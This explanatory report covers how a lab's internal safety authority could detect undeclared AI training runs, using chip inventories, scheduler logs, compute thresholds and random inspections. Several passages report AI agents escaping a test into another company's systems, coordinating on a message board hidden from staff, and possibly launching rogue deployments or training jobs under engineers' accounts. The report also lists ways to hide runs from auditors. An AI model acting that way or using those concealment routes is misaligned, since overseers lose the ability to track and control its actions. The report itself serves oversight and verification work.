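# Detecting undeclared training runs on an AI lab's own compute clusters

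## How a lab's cluster runs work, and what the safety authority has to prove

An AI lab trains a model on a cluster, a large group of specialised chips wired together in a data centre. The cluster repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model does well on its training data. One such computation, from start to finish, is a training run. Detecting undeclared training runs means finding out whether a lab has carried out a run that it did not report to the people who oversee it.

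Suppose a lab has an internal safety authority to which it must report every significant training run, with the run's purpose, size, hardware and dates. A run on the resulting list is a declared run. Training that the lab leaves off the list, or reports as something else, is an undeclared run. The list comes from the operator, meaning the people who run the clusters and control their software. The authority can't tell from the list alone whether something is missing, so it needs other evidence. Most research on what that evidence could be addresses a different situation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), for example, considers governments like those of the United States and China, each checking that the other keeps to a treaty. Only some of its methods suit an authority inside a lab.

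### A pause that outsiders could not check

In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of its training, which is the kind of claim such an authority would have to check. In July its AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have dangerous hacking ability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a kind of training through trial and feedback, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, while smaller-scale training had continued. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said the large run had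 restarted on 28 August and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Anyone could see that Astra had not gone on sale. Beyond that, the closest thing to outside confirmation is a White House official's remark in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official confirmed only that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay, not the state of its clusters. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) relayed what the company told reporters at a briefing. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both turned to METR, an independent evaluation group, for an outside review, but Fortune (2026) reported that the review concerned the incidents and not the pauses that followed.

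OpenAI gave no start or end date for the pause and no size for the paused run in chips or in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure training). Without those details, even a sceptic with a full set of meters would not have known which reading would contradict the claim. OpenAI also named nobody outside the company who had checked the claim.

The pause did not stop the clusters, either. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". If other jobs took over the chips that the pause freed, someone watching the clusters' total activity would have seen little change. A safety authority would face that situation every day, because a lab that stops one run can give the chips to other work at once.

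Anthropic made a similar claim on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale internal research continued, and the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anyone who wanted to verify the delay would have to show that no run had begun on machines that the lab had deliberately isolated.

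### What a training run does to the machines

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. A server commonly holds eight GPUs joined by very fast links, and a network of cables and switches connects the servers. A single chip would take centuries to train a leading model and could not hold the model in its memory, so engineers split the model and the training data across thousands of chips that work in step.

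Training is a short cycle that the chips repeat. In a model that learns to predict text, the cycle starts with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model to guess each next word. The software combines the errors in those guesses into one number, the loss. In the backward pass, the chips go back through the same layers and calculate the gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) rose a little. Chips that hold copies of the same weights swap and average their gradients over the network. In the weight update, the software changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle starts again with new text. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times over weeks or months.

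During a long run on thousands of chips, some chips fail, and one failed server can stop the whole run. The software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights and whatever else it needs to resume. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, the weights alone take up two terabytes. Checkpoints are useful to the safety authority because a hidden run is pointless unless somebody stores the resulting weights, though the operator controls the storage too.

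Engineers usually get chips by submitting a job to a job scheduler, a program that takes requests for a number of chips for a number of hours, queues each request until enough chips are free, and then starts the job. The scheduler records who asked for what, when the job began and ended, and which servers it used. One widely used system is Kubernetes. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024) reports that OpenAI's research infrastructure was built on Kubernetes inside Microsoft's Azure cloud. The scheduler also records the name the requester gave the job, but it cannot check whether that name describes the job accurately.

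Several kinds of work go through the same queue. Pre-training runs the cycle described above on an enormous body of text. It gives a model its basic abilities and normally takes the most computation. Fine-tuning repeats the cycle on a finished model with a smaller, chosen set of examples, and usually takes far less computation. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the software updates the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Evaluation tests a model, and serving, also called inference, answers users' requests. Both need only forward passes and leave the weights unchanged.

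Reinforcement learning makes this distinction less clear, because generating the attempts also takes only forward passes. For a good part of such a run, the chips do the same work as chips that answer customers.

The clearest physical difference between training and serving is in the network, because only training has to move gradients. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could allow a group of, say, 128 chips fast links among themselves but only a low-bandwidth connection to everything else, enough for the text of answers but not for gradients. Under a treaty that forbids large training runs, inspectors could impose that limit everywhere. A lab whose business is training models could accept it only on the chips it sets aside for serving, and an undeclared run could then use the others.

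### The claim, stated exactly

Checking a declared run and showing that no other run took place are separate problems. The authority can examine a declared run's code, training data, checkpoints and logs, which should fit together, but it has no such records for a run that may not exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, bases its whole scheme on this division. For declared uses of computing power, an inspector has to verify that models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims (subgoal 1A) and that the models, data and code have the required properties, such as a given result on a safety test (1B). For undeclared uses, the inspector has to verify that known uses account for all the activity in known AI data centres (2A) and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered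 collections of chips (2B).

The safety authority's task is 2A on the scale of one company. It also includes a little of 2B, because the operator may have chips that are missing from the inventory. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for multiple months, but an authority inside a lab may care about smaller runs.

The authority wants to be able to state that, between two given dates, the lab did no training above an agreed size on the machines it controls, apart from the runs it declared. This is a negative claim, so confirming declared runs cannot prove it, however many are checked. The authority could repeat twenty declared jobs, find that each matches its description, and still not know whether the lab had also done an undeclared run.

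The claim is provable only because the number of chips is finite. Ten thousand chips can supply at most 240,000 chip-hours a day (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour). If declared training and other known work used nearly all of those hours, too few may remain for a run of the agreed size. Scher and Thiergart describe this approach for treaties. The owner of a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do, inspectors check the registry, and the owner then argues that too few unverified chip-hours are left for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that this last argument is not trivial for most methods of classifying chip activity.

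For an authority inside a lab, the proof becomes a chain with four links:

1. The authority knows every chip.
2. It has counted every chip-hour.
3. It has an explanation for each block of hours.
4. Each explanation is true.

A hidden run can escape detection in several ways. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. Suppose a hidden run uses 500 of those chips for the whole month, which takes 360,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the total. If the inventory omits those 500 chips, the records for the other 9,500 still add up. If the inventory includes them but the operator's records list them as under repair, their hours are not counted. If the authority allows 5% of hours to go unexplained, the run fits within that allowance. And if the operator files the run as an evaluation, its hours are all accounted for under a false label.

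The authority can't substitute one remedy for another, because reading serial numbers in the server hall won't expose a false label, and repeating a declared job won't reveal a chip that nobody listed.

### An inspector outside and an authority inside

The inspected side will not hand over its code and weights to an inspector from another state, so Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors repeat parts of declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Most of the methods they survey need years of development, but they point out that more access, such as physical inspection, can often make up for missing technology. They add that even temporary access to the code would make it easier to recognise what chips are doing, because the inspector would have correctly labelled examples to compare with.

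If the lab grants it the right, an internal authority can routinely read the scheduler's records, open the code, walk through the building and ask an engineer what a job was for. Outsiders can get less access even when a lab lets them in. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted assessors from four independent organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it offered them checkpoints, source code and training data. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors had no access to the company's internal messages and that their contact with staff was largely limited to employees OpenAI had approved in advance.

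Reviewing jobs one by one is also feasible, at least in part. After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI says it then reviewed each affected workload individually to decide whether it could safely resume. The operator did this review itself, and it covered only some of the work on the clusters.

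The authority's position inside the lab makes it dependent on the operator. Its staff read the scheduler's records through accounts that the operator grants, on servers that the operator administers, and an operator who can start an unlisted job may also be able to delete its entry. An outside inspector treats such logs as unverified from the start and wants separate devices to test them. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. The scheme relies on these layers being largely independent. Inside a lab, the scheduler's log, the chips' own readings and the network monitoring may all pass through the same few administrators. If so, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

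How much this matters depends on who is hiding the run. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary with the resources of a state. A team inside a lab that wants chips for a side project cannot manufacture counterfeit hardware, and it needs colleagues to keep quiet. According to Baker and colleagues, the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If management wants the list to be complete, the treaty literature is probably too pessimistic. If management itself ordered the hidden run, the operator's whole staff may be under instruction to conceal it, and the authority is not much better off than a foreign inspector.

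The lab is the harder case in another respect. Scher and Thiergart want to show that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, so a method that reliably told training from serving would answer much of their question. In a lab with a dozen declared runs in progress, the authority also has to find out which model a chip is training and whether that model has been declared.

The question of an inside authority would be most pressing in a joint international lab, where member states would rely on one body to tell them what the lab was training. Such a lab is only a proposal. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its operator and its safety authority might well answer to different governments, and the authority would then need evidence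 that did not depend on the operator's good will.

Sometimes the operator does not know either. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the July break-in and had left notes for one another on a message board that the company's employees did not know about. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all training and inference that used tools. An authority could have interviewed every engineer, received only honest answers, and still learned nothing about the board. The scheduler's records would hardly have helped, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running a cyber evaluation.

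## Which hidden runs would matter: side projects, relabelled experiments and fine-tuning

The safety authority wants to be able to say that the lab did no undeclared training above a certain size, but that size still has to be agreed. If the limit is too high, the lab could train something dangerous without breaking its own rule. If it is too low, researchers have to report every short experiment, and no measurement on the cluster will be precise enough to show that the list of declared runs is complete. A run is significant if it is large or risky enough that the lab has to declare it. People have to judge this before the run starts, without knowing what it will produce.

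### Counting operations and counting hours

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. A company that puts such a model on the European market must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

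A safety authority could not simply copy the European figure. The law concerns models that a company places on the market, and a hidden model may never go on sale. The Commission also lets companies leave some work out of the count, including model evaluations and exploratory research that helps a later model only through what the researchers learned. Those exemptions are reasonable for measuring how much computation went into a product, but inside a lab they would cover much of the work in which someone could hide a run. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a company could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took slightly more than 10^25.

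Reinforcement learning also raises the question of which chips to count. If a company generates 100 private training samples and keeps only the best 10, the Commission wants it to count the computation used to generate all 100. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of models trained partly by reinforcement learning, also includes in its count 32 chips that did no training but ran other models to score the attempts throughout each reinforcement-learning stage. An authority that looked only at the chips updating the weights would miss both the sample generation and the scoring.

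FLOP is also a calculated figure. One method the Commission accepts multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they achieved. The authority can check the first two against the lab's machines, but it usually has to get the utilisation from the operator. Chip-hours are therefore a better unit for a limit the authority itself has to police. The rule would have to name a reference chip, because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one.

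Both units measure the size of a computation, which is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, still consider training compute the best proxy available before a model is deployed. They note that it tracks capability and rises with cost, that developers can estimate it in advance, and that outsiders can check it. But they recommend it for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they warn that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. A lab's safety authority can easily find the lab's largest run, because much of the company is probably working towards it. It could overlook smaller runs, for which compute is the least reliable proxy.

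### Judging a run by its result

The authority ultimately cares about what the trained model can do. If a rule required the lab to declare any run that produces a model able to break into well-defended computer systems, for example, the lab could only tell whether the rule applied by testing the finished model, and a model from an undeclared run never reaches the testers. A researcher who had to predict the result before the run could make an honest mistake.

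The lab can test the model that a run starts from. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both begin with existing weights, so the lab could require a declaration for any run, however short, that changes a model it already considers dangerous. Everyone would then know in advance whether a run had to be declared.

EU law also has a rule for modified models, though its purpose is to decide which company is responsible. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's legal duties for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the high-risk class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third and calls the criterion "primarily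 forward-looking".

The Commission treats everything from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as the life of one model, so if a company later fine-tunes its own model, the compute it uses adds to the same total.

### The case of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. DeepSeek built it from V3, a large model it had already pre-trained. In the main experiment, called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3 on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and a program scored its answers. DeepSeek's Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the model's score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

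DeepSeek's R1 training run was small by the standards of the field. It used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips and cost $294,000, according to the Nature article cited in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version that DeepSeek posted online, reports that R1-Zero took about 198 hours on those chips and the final R1 took about 80 more. With 5,000 chip-hours for preparing fine-tuning data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours. Pre-training V3 had taken about 2.66 million, according to *What went into training DeepSeek R1* by the research group Epoch AI. Turning V3 into a strong reasoner therefore added less than 6% to the chip-hours used in pre-training. On the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, it would have used 2% of one month's chip-hours.

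These figures leave out DeepSeek's earlier trial of the method on a smaller model and different chips. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives a higher estimate for the reinforcement learning, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and $1 million, or roughly 20% of the cost of pre-training V3, but stresses how uncertain this is. DeepSeek's own chip-hours give about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, if the chips ran at half the peak speed that the Commission lists for the closely related H100. The EU's threshold is nearly 40 times the lower figure and about 17 times the higher one. If another company had done the work on DeepSeek's weights, it would not have met the one-third criterion on either estimate.

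OpenAI's o1 is a second example, though the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over the earlier GPT-4o on science and mathematics questions to reasoning training rather than to much more training compute. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to confirm or refute this. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only leading developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training.

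A mathematics competition does not test how dangerous a model is, and a short run will not improve every skill this much. Guo and colleagues needed problems whose answers a program could check reliably. Their model did not improve greatly at software engineering, where slow evaluation had kept them from using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Whether a run of this size could improve a dangerous skill as much depends partly on whether a program can score that skill. A program can score some kinds of hacking, since an attack on a test system either works or fails.

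Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a reason to expect fewer such jumps. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, he calculates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when answering. He argues that the recent gains were affordable because developers had started from a very low base. If he is right, a few hundred chips will add little to a model that has already been through heavy reinforcement learning. But a newly pre-trained model is still at that low base, and labs that keep pre-training will keep producing such models. Guo and colleagues concluded that pre-trained models have substantial unused potential for reasoning. An authority with limited time would do well to watch who has access to the latest pre-trained weights.

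### Lower limits and running totals

R1 is the obvious example to cite in arguing that compute thresholds miss the runs that matter. A lab that wants to keep thresholds can set a much lower one for runs that start from a model already above some capability level. It can also keep a running total of the compute used for each model and all its descendants, as the Commission does when it counts a company's later training towards the same model.

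Suppose that a team had secretly carried out R1's reinforcement learning in a lab whose best model was V3. The running total would not have revealed it, because Epoch AI's estimates imply that pre-training V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and that and the reinforcement learning together come to less than 4 × 10^24, well under the European line. The lower limit would have applied only if V3 had already been above the capability line, and a model that scored 15.6% on the competition might easily have been below it, since the jump in ability happened during the hidden run. An ordinary limit of 100,000 chip-hours would have worked, but only just, since R1-Zero alone used about 101,000.

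Suppose a lab has a model that may be dangerously good at hacking, as OpenAI suspected of Astra. A team fine-tunes it on 64 chips for two days, which takes 3,072 chip-hours, or roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP. The training examples might teach the model to give customers shorter answers, or to stop refusing requests for help with an attack. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning can compromise a published model's safety protections. Both runs would start from the same model and use the same number of chip-hours, so no compute limit could distinguish them.

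A running total handles this second case badly. Once the parent has passed the line, every descendant is past it too, however small the adjustment. If the parent is still below the line, two days on 64 chips will almost never push the total over. The lower limit does work here, but it also requires the customer-service team to file a report, which seems acceptable as long as the lab has only a few models above the line. Running totals are still worth keeping because they stop a team from restarting the count with each new job.

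A lab with 10,000 chips could combine these ideas and call a run significant if it meets either of two conditions:

1. The whole effort uses more than 100,000 chip-hours, including the chips that generate and score attempts.
2. The run uses more than 1,000 chip-hours to change a model above a capability line, or one of the lab's leading pre-trained models that has had no reinforcement learning yet.

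The lab needs two size thresholds, and their exact values matter less than having both. The larger is 1.4% of the cluster's monthly chip-hours, and careful accounting might detect a run of that size. The smaller is about 0.014%, and comparing totals could not rule out a run that small. For those runs, the authority has to monitor model weights as well as chips, by keeping the list of sensitive models short and recording every job that reads one.

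### How a run goes missing from the list

The simplest case is a side project, where a researcher uses spare chip allowance to start a training run without asking anyone. The job appears in the scheduler under the researcher's own name, and only the declaration is missing. Most side projects would be far below 100,000 chip-hours, so they matter mainly when they start from one of the sensitive models.

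Other runs start with approval but grow beyond what was approved. DeepSeek's work shows how naturally this can happen. The team tried its method on a model with 30 billion parameters, found the results promising, and scaled up to one with 660 billion. An authority that had approved only the trial would have had an accurate declaration of it but no record of the larger run. An approval therefore needs to name the parent model and set a limit in chip-hours, so that a larger run requires a new approval.

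A training job labelled as evaluation or serving is harder to spot, and the label may have been true when the engineer wrote it. Suppose an evaluation has a model attempt thousands of coding problems and saves the attempts with their scores. If a later job fine-tunes the model on the successful ones, the evaluation has become the first stage of a training run. Under the Commission's method for private synthetic data, the computation used to generate the saved attempts would then count as training. The authority would need to know how an evaluation's output was used as well as what the job did while it ran.

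Small fine-tunes go unreported because people don't think of them as training runs. An engineer who adjusts a model's tone on a handful of servers may sincerely believe that the reporting rule is meant for larger runs. That is usually correct, except for the few models where a small change could do harm.

A lab can split one large effort into several jobs that each stay below the limit. This adds almost no overhead, because each job can continue from the previous one's last checkpoint. Splitting R1 into two jobs of 73,500 chip-hours would have kept each under a limit of 100,000 per job. An honest project can also stay below the limit because it runs in stages. DeepSeek's final R1 stage took 41,000 chip-hours, so a limit applied to each job separately would not have covered it. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole effort, and the authority has to work out from the scheduler's records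 which jobs belong together.

Finally, an AI agent may have started the run. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not to make them highly robust. A rogue deployment need not involve training, but an agent whose credentials let it submit jobs to the cluster could submit a training job too, and the scheduler might record it under the engineer whose account the agent was using. That engineer could truthfully deny knowing about it. If each agent has its own account, with a named employee responsible for it, the authority can at least tell the agent's jobs from the employee's.

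### Carelessness and concealment

Most of these runs could go unreported by accident or on purpose. An engineer who forgets to declare a run has no reason to alter the records, so the scheduler still lists the job with its real size and dates. The authority can find it by comparing that list with the declarations and asking the owner. Better still, the lab could make the mistake difficult by having the scheduler refuse any job above the limit that has no declaration number, and warn the owner when a series of smaller jobs approaches the limit. A short grace period for late reports would also help, since someone who expects punishment for a forgotten form has a reason to hide the run.

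Someone concealing a run can choose a false label, keep each job just under a published limit or, with enough access, remove the job from the records. Asking the owner is useless in these cases, so the authority needs evidence the owner can't control, such as an independent count of the chips or readings from its own power meters. It can also examine a random sample of jobs below the limit, so that keeping jobs small doesn't guarantee that they go unexamined. These checks take more equipment and staff time, and applying them to every late form would waste both.

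A single discrepancy seldom shows the authority whether a run was mislabelled by mistake or on purpose. A fine-tuning job called "eval" may come from an engineer who copied an old script and forgot to change the name, or from one who hoped nobody would look. After an honest mistake, the code, training data and checkpoints are normally where the job's settings point, and they match the hours the scheduler recorded. Someone disguising the run would have to alter several of those records consistently, and could make an error in any of them.

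The authority should treat jobs from AI agents as possible attempts at concealment from the start, even if no employee meant to hide anything. An agent with an engineer's permissions can change whatever that engineer can, and it can do so without a human accomplice, so there may be no colleague who could report it.

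## Hardware inventories: knowing which chips exist

Every hidden run needs chips, and if those chips are missing from the authority's list, the lab doesn't have to account for their chip-hours and none of the later checks will cover them. Baker and colleagues point out that someone hiding a violation will exploit whichever part of a checking scheme is least likely to catch them, so the scheme is roughly as good as its weakest part.

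An authority inside a lab mostly has to find unlisted machines in buildings it can enter, and track machines the lab has rented, lent or thrown away. The existing inventory is usually the operator's own database, so the authority needs a second list built from records that other people keep.

### Purchases and serial numbers

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study of how developers could evade limits on training, assumes a price of $25,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip, so 500 chips would cost about $12.5 million. A purchase of that size produces an order, an invoice, a payment and a delivery note, and the finance department holds much of this paperwork. The authority can compare the number of chips the lab paid for with the number in the inventory. It can also ask the supplier for its shipping records, which the lab can't edit.

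Paperwork is weaker evidence against someone who planned the concealment before buying the chips. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments compare payments with customs data, and they expect evaders to respond by using shell companies or older chips. A lab might similarly order chips through a subsidiary or a research partner, so the authority needs the accounts of the whole group.

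A chip count also doesn't show which chips are present. If the operator swaps 100 listed chips for 100 unlisted ones, the total stays the same, but an inspector can detect the swap by checking serial numbers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for how governments could verify rules on training, notes that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, where it can be read both physically and through software. The newsletter writer nacicankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that the Taiwanese manufacturer must therefore hold a complete list of the AI chips it has produced.

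TSMC's list could show that a chip is genuine, but not who owns it. Shavit proposed a directory that would link every chip to an owner from the factory onwards, with updates whenever someone resold or damaged a chip. This would require a group of governments. A lab can set up a smaller version by having the server maker send the serial numbers in each delivery directly to the authority before the operator unpacks anything.

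The authority can then use software to read every chip's serial number, which takes minutes even for 10,000 chips. Because these readings pass through the operator's systems, the authority should also read some of the numbers from the hardware itself.

### What the building can hold

Every server needs electricity, cooling and usually a network connection, and these limit how many machines a hall can run. Suppose a hall can supply 5 megawatts to its servers, and each eight-chip server needs 10 kilowatts at full load. The hall can run at most 500 servers, or 4,000 chips. If the inventory lists 480 servers there, no more than 160 unlisted chips could run at full power alongside them. If it lists 300 servers, up to 1,600 unlisted chips could.

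This comparison is therefore useful when the hall is full but nearly useless when it is half empty. It also assumes that chips run at full load, so it underestimates how many can fit if the operator limits each chip's power. Cooling capacity gives a second estimate of the same upper limit, because almost all the electricity that servers use becomes heat that the building has to remove.

Network equipment allows a more direct count. Each server in a training cluster occupies ports on the switches, so the authority can check that every cable in use leads to a server on its list. Someone could evade this check by connecting unlisted servers to a separate switch that is also unlisted.

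### Repairs, spares and retired chips

The list keeps changing because machines break. Rahman cites Meta's count of 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 144 failures a month. If each failure took an eight-chip server out of use for three days, about 115 chips would be out of service on an average day. If repairs took two weeks, nearly 540 would be.

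An operator who lists 500 chips as under repair may be slow at repairs or hiding working chips. Repair tickets, parts orders and the manufacturer's record of returned chips can help the authority tell which. The operator should also remove each returned chip from the inventory by serial number and add its replacement under the new chip's number.

Spare chips in a sealed box cannot run jobs, so the authority only has to check periodically that they are still there. Labs also keep spare servers plugged in to replace failed ones quickly. These servers could run a job at any moment, so the accounts of compute use should include their hours even when the operator describes them as idle.

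Rahman's results suggest that the authority should keep track of retired chips. He calculates that someone training in secret on small groups of machines would often do best with Nvidia's older A100, because it is cheap and has a lot of memory for its speed. By his figures, an A100 does a little under a third as much work as an H100. If the lab measures runs in H100 chip-hours, 500 retired A100s that somebody reconnected could do about 113,000 chip-hours in a month, which is more than the limit of 100,000 suggested earlier for a significant run.

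The authority should therefore keep a retired chip on the list until it has proof of disposal, such as a recycler's certificate with the serial number. Shavit proposes that inspectors investigate whenever an owner reports that many chips were lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

### Small clusters, rented chips and loans

Small development clusters exist for quick experiments, so labs have good reasons to leave them out of a strict inventory. Shavit also wanted to exempt some chips used for education and small-scale research, where the cost of compliance would be too high. But 16 chips take less than three days to reach 1,000 chip-hours, the suggested limit for runs that start from a sensitive model. Several small clusters can also contribute to one larger run.

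A registration limit based only on computing power can leave a loophole. Rahman examines a treaty proposal that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Fifty A100s fall just below that limit but have about three times as much memory as 16 H100s, so they can hold a much larger model. He recommends limiting memory as well as computing power. An authority inside a lab can list every chip and apply any exemptions only to paperwork.

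Test benches, where technicians try out repaired servers, often run outside the job scheduler. One eight-chip server on a bench can supply 5,760 chip-hours in a month. The authority can put benches on the inventory and make sure they cannot access the sensitive weights, which is simpler than watching everything technicians do on them.

A list of serial numbers would soon be out of date for rented chips, because a cloud provider may move a customer's work from one machine to another. The authority should instead count chip-hours, using records that the provider sends it directly. This may apply to a lab's main clusters as well as to occasional extra capacity. The count will miss any account that the authority doesn't know about. Payments to cloud companies, including those on company cards, should reveal most of these accounts, but one that runs on free credits may involve no payment.

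A lab that lends servers to a university or another company may keep the right to use them remotely, so the loan agreement should say who controls them. The authority should keep the servers on its list until the borrower confirms their serial numbers and accepts responsibility for reporting their use. For chips on their way from the factory to the buyer, Shavit proposed making the most recent holder responsible for any that went missing, and the same rule would work for loans.

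### Inspections, seals and cameras

The authority still has to inspect the machines. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction, using identifiers that are hard to forge. They list this among their main methods and treat several others as supplements, because each of those covers too little or is too easy to evade. One supplement is to compare a building's design with the finished building, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites to check for hidden rooms.

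They also suggest cameras that show signs of tampering, which inspectors would check on site. Data centres usually have security cameras, but the operator may control the recordings, so the authority would need its own copy. Baker and colleagues propose protecting monitoring devices with enclosures that visibly show if anyone has opened them. The authority could seal a cage of spares or retired servers with a simpler version. A broken seal would show that someone opened the cage, but not what they did with the chips.

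Inspectors can discover that chips have been sold, lent or moved by picking entries from the inventory and trying to find the chips, but this won't reveal chips that were never listed. To find those, they also have to pick rack positions, storerooms and network cables at random and check whether each machine they find is on the inventory.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a fraction p of the chips on the list is missing or misused, and an inspector who checks one of those chips always notices. One randomly chosen chip will be fine with probability 1 − p. If the inspector checks s chips and each choice is independent of the others, the probability that all of them are fine is

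(1 − p)^s

so the chance of finding at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − p)^s. With p = 1% and s = 300, the chance of missing every bad chip is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, which gives roughly 95% detection. The table shows how quickly this gets worse as the bad share shrinks.

| Bad share of chips | Bad chips in a cluster of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
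| 1% | 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% | 2,995 |

When the share p of bad chips is small, 95% detection takes about 3/p checks. This slightly overestimates the number needed for a cluster of this size, because an inspector wouldn't check the same chip twice. Checking about 2,600 different chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten bad ones, but that is still a quarter of the cluster. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 300 checks a month would take about four inspectors, and 3,000 a month would take 36.

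Catching a hidden run takes more inspections on a larger cluster, because the run uses a smaller share of the chips. Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within 30 days. An owner of 1,000 chips would need 243 inspections a year, and an owner of 100,000 chips would need 24,300.

Someone who uses fewer chips for longer gains very little if the inspections continue. If they use 50 chips for two months instead of 100 for one, each check is half as likely to find one of them, but the inspector makes twice as many checks, so the chance of detection stays at about 95%.

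The formula also assumes that the inspector can recognise a misused chip. A missing chip is easy to notice, but a chip that trained a hidden model last week looks like any other. Shavit proposed that the chip's built-in software save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days. The operator would then have to show which training run had produced those weights. The share of chips holding evidence of a run is smaller than the share that took part in it, because some chips may not have saved anything during the run. If f is the average number of records a day and T is the length of the run in days, the chance that a chip holds at least one record from the run is 1 − e^(−fT). This is 95% for a 30-day run and 18% for a two-day run.

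The two-day fine-tune from the previous section used 64 chips, which is 0.64% of a 10,000-chip cluster. Only about 0.12% of the cluster's chips would both have taken part and hold a record, so even if the lab had this recording system, 300 checks would find the run only 29% of the time. Chipmakers would also have to build the recording into their products, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips could withstand a determined attacker.

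Inspectors can save time by checking every chip in each server they open, but this can weaken the check without anyone noticing. A hidden run on 100 chips would probably occupy 12 or 13 whole servers. An inspector who opens 38 servers and checks all eight chips in each examines 304 chips but makes only 38 independent choices. The chance of catching the run is then about 32%, compared with 95% if the 304 chips were chosen independently.

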